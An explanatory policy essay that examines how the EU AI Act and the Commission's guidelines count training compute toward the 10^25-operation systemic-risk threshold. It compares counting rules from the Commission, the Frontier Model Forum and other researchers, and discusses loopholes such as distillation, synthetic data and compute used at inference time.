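The European Union's AI Act avoids the problem that changing chip rents would have caused under California's SB 1047. Its main threshold for AI models is 10^25 operations. An operation counts the same whether the chip rented for $1.70 an hour or $3.53, so a developer can't get below the threshold by waiting for cheaper chips.

The developer still has to decide which operations to include. Making a model can involve a final training run, machine-written training data, a larger teacher model and several abandoned attempts. In an example worked out below, the same model took 6 × 10^24 operations by the narrowest count, below the legal threshold, and 5.4 × 10^25 by the widest, above it.

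### A presumption that developers can contest

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The model's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

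Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate these models, reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model has systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. At the 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour used for the American laws, that much computing costs $14 million.

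A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computing before the main pre-training run begins.

When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. The provider cannot base its argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to manage. If the Commission accepts the argument, the heavier duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk if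 its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

"Most advanced" has no fixed meaning in the guidelines, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. A company could release a model in 2027 that would have been in the higher tier in 2025, and argue successfully that it no longer belongs there. This makes sense if the aim is to monitor the leading models, but less so if the aim is to catch developers who are behind them, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous after the leading models surpass it.

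The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

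### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines then make several exceptions.

| Activity | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
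| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training helper models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them | No |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |
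| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. Leaving out the computing used to generate training data can make a count almost meaningless. Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla give an extreme case in a 2025 study, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, for the Commission's research centre. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the computing.

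Erben and colleagues would count the computing used to generate data if the data depends on the current state of the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's moves did. They would leave out a fixed dataset that the developer could reuse for other models. The Commission counts the generation of private synthetic data but not public synthetic data, because the public data may be impossible to distinguish from other data online. Its rule seems easier to apply, but a developer just above the threshold could lower its count by publishing its synthetic data.

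The exception for teacher models is probably the most important one. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 almost certainly left out a teacher's training too, but that teacher was small. Leaving out teachers could matter more for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the threshold. DeepSeek then trained separate expert models and trained a single model to imitate them. If those experts are "parent models" under the guidelines, their training doesn't count, and whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold could depend on how much computing the imitation took.

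Providers may estimate their total from the chips they used or from the model's design, and the estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and still followed the guidelines. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They wanted providers to report both estimates and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission lets providers choose a method, which is simpler but helps those whose lower estimate falls just below the threshold.

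These rules could change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists guidelines on the same subject dated 18 July 2026, a year after the first ones, which could mean a revision or a misprint.

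### When somebody else modifies the model

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its main pre-training run, and it treats everything the provider later does to improve the model as part of the same model. If a provider has used 9 × 10^24 operations and later uses another 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total passes the 10^25 threshold and the heavier duties begin.

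An outside company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. If the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the limit is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of heavier duties. For other models, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the changes.

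The Commission made the limit relative because training a large model takes more computing than training a small one on the same new data. Even a minor change to a large model could therefore exceed a fixed limit.

Few modifications use anywhere near a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The s1 run took about 10^19 operations, and its developers could have used about 100,000 times as many before reaching the limit. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into the reasoning model R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. An outsider who did this would not have become a provider under this test, even though R1 is very different from V3. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing than that. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, but expects more to do so as developers use more computing for them.

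The rule also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. If an outsider adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a model that took 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the outsider has added less than a third of the original amount, and the original provider stayed below the threshold, so neither company would have to notify the Commission under the ordinary rules.

### The industry's narrower count

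The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes a narrower way to measure training compute. The forum is an association of major AI companies, so its members have an interest in how regulators count. The forum agrees with the Commission that all operations should count equally regardless of numerical precision, and that calculations repeated to save memory should not count. It is stricter about approximations, which it says should change the total by less than 5%.

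The forum would leave out discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. This makes sense if the count is meant to indicate what the model can do, since a failed experiment doesn't make the finished model more dangerous. But if the count is meant to show how large a budget the developer needed, excluding discarded versions leaves out much of the evidence. Denain and Wu found that most research computing goes to something other than final runs.

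The forum thinks a developer that makes several versions of one pre-trained model should have to report only the best version in each period, perhaps every six months. Testing every version would be expensive and might reveal little. However, the version that does best on general benchmarks may not be the most dangerous, for example if another has had extra training in biology. The forum says developers could choose to report such versions.

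The brief doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. A developer could therefore follow it and leave out both.

### Counting the work upstream

Casper, Bailey and Schreier start from the opposite concern, that developers will move work out of the final training run to avoid regulation. Each of their seven principles either closes a loophole or prevents the rules from burdening the wrong people.

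| Principle | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count all technical work that goes into the final system | A developer could move work into data generation or a teacher model |
| Leave out resources that are freely and openly available | A small team that downloads a large model would look like a frontier developer |
| Leave out work that only reduces risks to society | A developer near the threshold could save computing by skipping safety work |
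| Allow estimates | A developer could use the difficulty of an exact count as an excuse to report nothing |
| Require itemised accounts | A single total could hide what the developer left out |
| Use separate triggers for cost and compute | A developer could replace expensive human data with computing, or the reverse |
| Update the rules | A developer could adopt a new method that the old rules don't mention |

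The safety exemption covers only computing used solely for safety. Training a model to follow instructions may make it refuse more harmful requests, but it also makes the model more useful, so a developer shouldn't be able to exclude all of that training. The Commission instead exempts tests that only diagnose problems and counts any training that changes the model's parameters, even if its sole purpose is safety.

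Counting the computing used to train a teacher model conflicts with exempting open resources. If both principles applied, the weaker version of s1 could have the higher total, because its teacher was proprietary and the better version's was open. That result makes no sense if the total is supposed to indicate how dangerous the student model is.

The exemption is easier to defend as a way to decide whom to regulate. Anyone can use an open teacher, so using one doesn't distinguish a company from thousands of others. Without the exemption, a university group that spent $14 on fine-tuning might have to report the tens of millions of dollars of computing behind the models it used. A company could try to exploit the exemption by releasing its own teacher, but that would give its competitors the more powerful model, and any rules for open models of that size would still apply to the teacher.

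If all of a teacher model's training compute is counted towards each of its students, the same compute is counted again for every student. This matters little for a threshold, because regulators look at one model at a time and don't need to add up the totals.

### One model under three counts

Suppose a company trains a large model for its own use and then uses it to teach a smaller one, which it sells in Europe. The company generates private synthetic data for the smaller model and abandons several attempts to train it before the final run, which reuses none of their weights.

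| Component | Operations | Frontier Model Forum | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 6 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data | 3 × 10^24 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Proprietary teacher | 4 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Excluded | Counts |
| Discarded runs | 5 × 10^24 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Total | | 6 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
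| Above 10^25? | | No | No | Yes |

The smaller model would stay below the threshold under the forum's count even if the company included the synthetic data, and it is 10% below the threshold under the Commission's count. If the final run had started from the weights of the discarded runs, the Commission would also count the training that produced those weights, and the total could reach 1.4 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

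By the broad count, the teacher's computing alone puts the model over the threshold. If the teacher were open, the total would fall to 1.4 × 10^25, and the model would be over the threshold only because of the discarded runs. Without those runs too, the total would be 9 × 10^24, the same as the Commission's. The discarded runs are harder to classify under the principles of Casper and colleagues if the company also used what it learned from them in other models.

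The Commission's total probably understates the smaller model's abilities. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that distillation could let a company approach frontier abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. Even if distillation only cut the computing needed to a third, this model would be about as capable as one trained without a teacher on 2.7 × 10^25 operations. But a student rarely learns everything its teacher can do, so the broad total probably overstates the model's abilities.

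At 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the final run costs $8.4 million and all the work in the table costs $76 million. A developer with access to the teacher model's answers could build a similar model for close to $8.4 million, while one that had to create its own teacher would need closer to $76 million.

The Commission's exclusion of teacher models would matter less if the company also sold the teacher in Europe, because the company would then have to meet the heavier duties for the teacher. The case is harder if the company only uses the teacher internally. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it provides to others, but it is unclear whether training another model counts as such a process.

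### Computing as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute thresholds to find models that deserve a closer look, so the thresholds don't have to measure risk accurately. Tests and risk assessments would then help decide what precautions a model needs. Heim and Koessler consider training compute the most suitable metric for the first step because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

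The alternatives to compute thresholds have practical problems. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that judging every model directly by its dangerous abilities would mean running expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly have none. This would hurt start-ups most. Users are easier to count, but nobody knows how many a model will have until after its release, when a dangerous model may already have done harm.

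The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats the threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and says regulators need a way to update it. A model's average error changes quite smoothly with training compute, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. According to the article, arithmetic performance in the GPT-3 family jumped from near zero at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Regulators can't use a threshold to predict exactly when such a jump will happen, but they can use it to choose which models to test for one.

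Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing and risk is highly uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds like these to work well. Later developments have strengthened her argument. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training compute made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act, and was then a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, which can greatly improve a model without appearing in simple counts of compute.

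Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2% as much computing as its original training. They add that small models still seem to lack the flexible reasoning of larger ones. That limitation supports using a threshold to find broadly capable models, but the mathematics result means that a model well below the threshold could be strong in one dangerous field.

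Some of the evidence for a shift away from pre-training was weaker than it seemed. Erben and colleagues relied on an estimate that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of R1's computing on post-training. Post-training took only about 5% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek later published, and probably a smaller share of the operations, because the chips worked so inefficiently during reinforcement learning. Even so, that small share changed what the model could do, which is the critics' main point.

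### How many models should the filter catch?

A fixed threshold catches more models every year as developers use more computing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Regulators probably could not examine that many models thoroughly.

For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year. They wanted it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggested setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it would rise automatically. The Commission's guidelines kept 10^25.

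A rising threshold would help a small regulator use its time well, but the regulator would lose track of any ability that becomes cheaper to reach. Keeping such an ability under scrutiny would require a lower threshold. Erben and colleagues recognise this conflict and point out that society may also learn to cope with a once-dangerous ability, which would be a reason to let the threshold rise. That is plausible for software flaws that defenders can fix, but less so for biological weapons.

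Erben and colleagues warn that each definition encourages developers to design models that comply technically but avoid its purpose. Excluding teacher models from the Commission's count, for instance, makes distillation more attractive to a company that wants to stay below 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would therefore count by default all computing that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters, and allow exceptions only under clear criteria.

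### Computing spent when people use the model

Reasoning models can do better on a hard problem if they spend more time on it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this undermines laws that assume progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. The Act counts computing used to improve a model before deployment, so it doesn't count the computing a finished model uses to serve its users. Reinforcement learning before release counts, including the computing used to generate answers as private training data.

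Running a model can take very little computing compared with training it. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, not counting the extra work for very long texts. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so the 100 million tokens of a long simulated cyberattack take about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the computing used in its pre-training. Britain's AI Security Institute calculated that one such attempt costs $1.19, so an attacker could give the model ten times as many tokens for about $12.

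Transformer suggests that regulators could count reinforcement learning or the computing used to run a model towards their thresholds. Reinforcement learning is fairly easy to add, and the Commission already counts it. The computing used to run a model is much harder to add, because the total depends on what customers do after its release. A popular chatbot can use several orders of magnitude more operations to answer users than were used to train it, but most of those operations may come from millions of people asking simple questions.

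A better way to deal with computing at the time of use is to test a model before release with a generous amount of computing. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, and regulators could insist that the tests allow long attempts. But the heavier duties would normally apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations only if the Commission designated it, even if the model becomes dangerous when a user runs it with enough computing. Caputo doubts that the Commission has the resources to examine many models closely outside a small group of well-known companies, and expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests.
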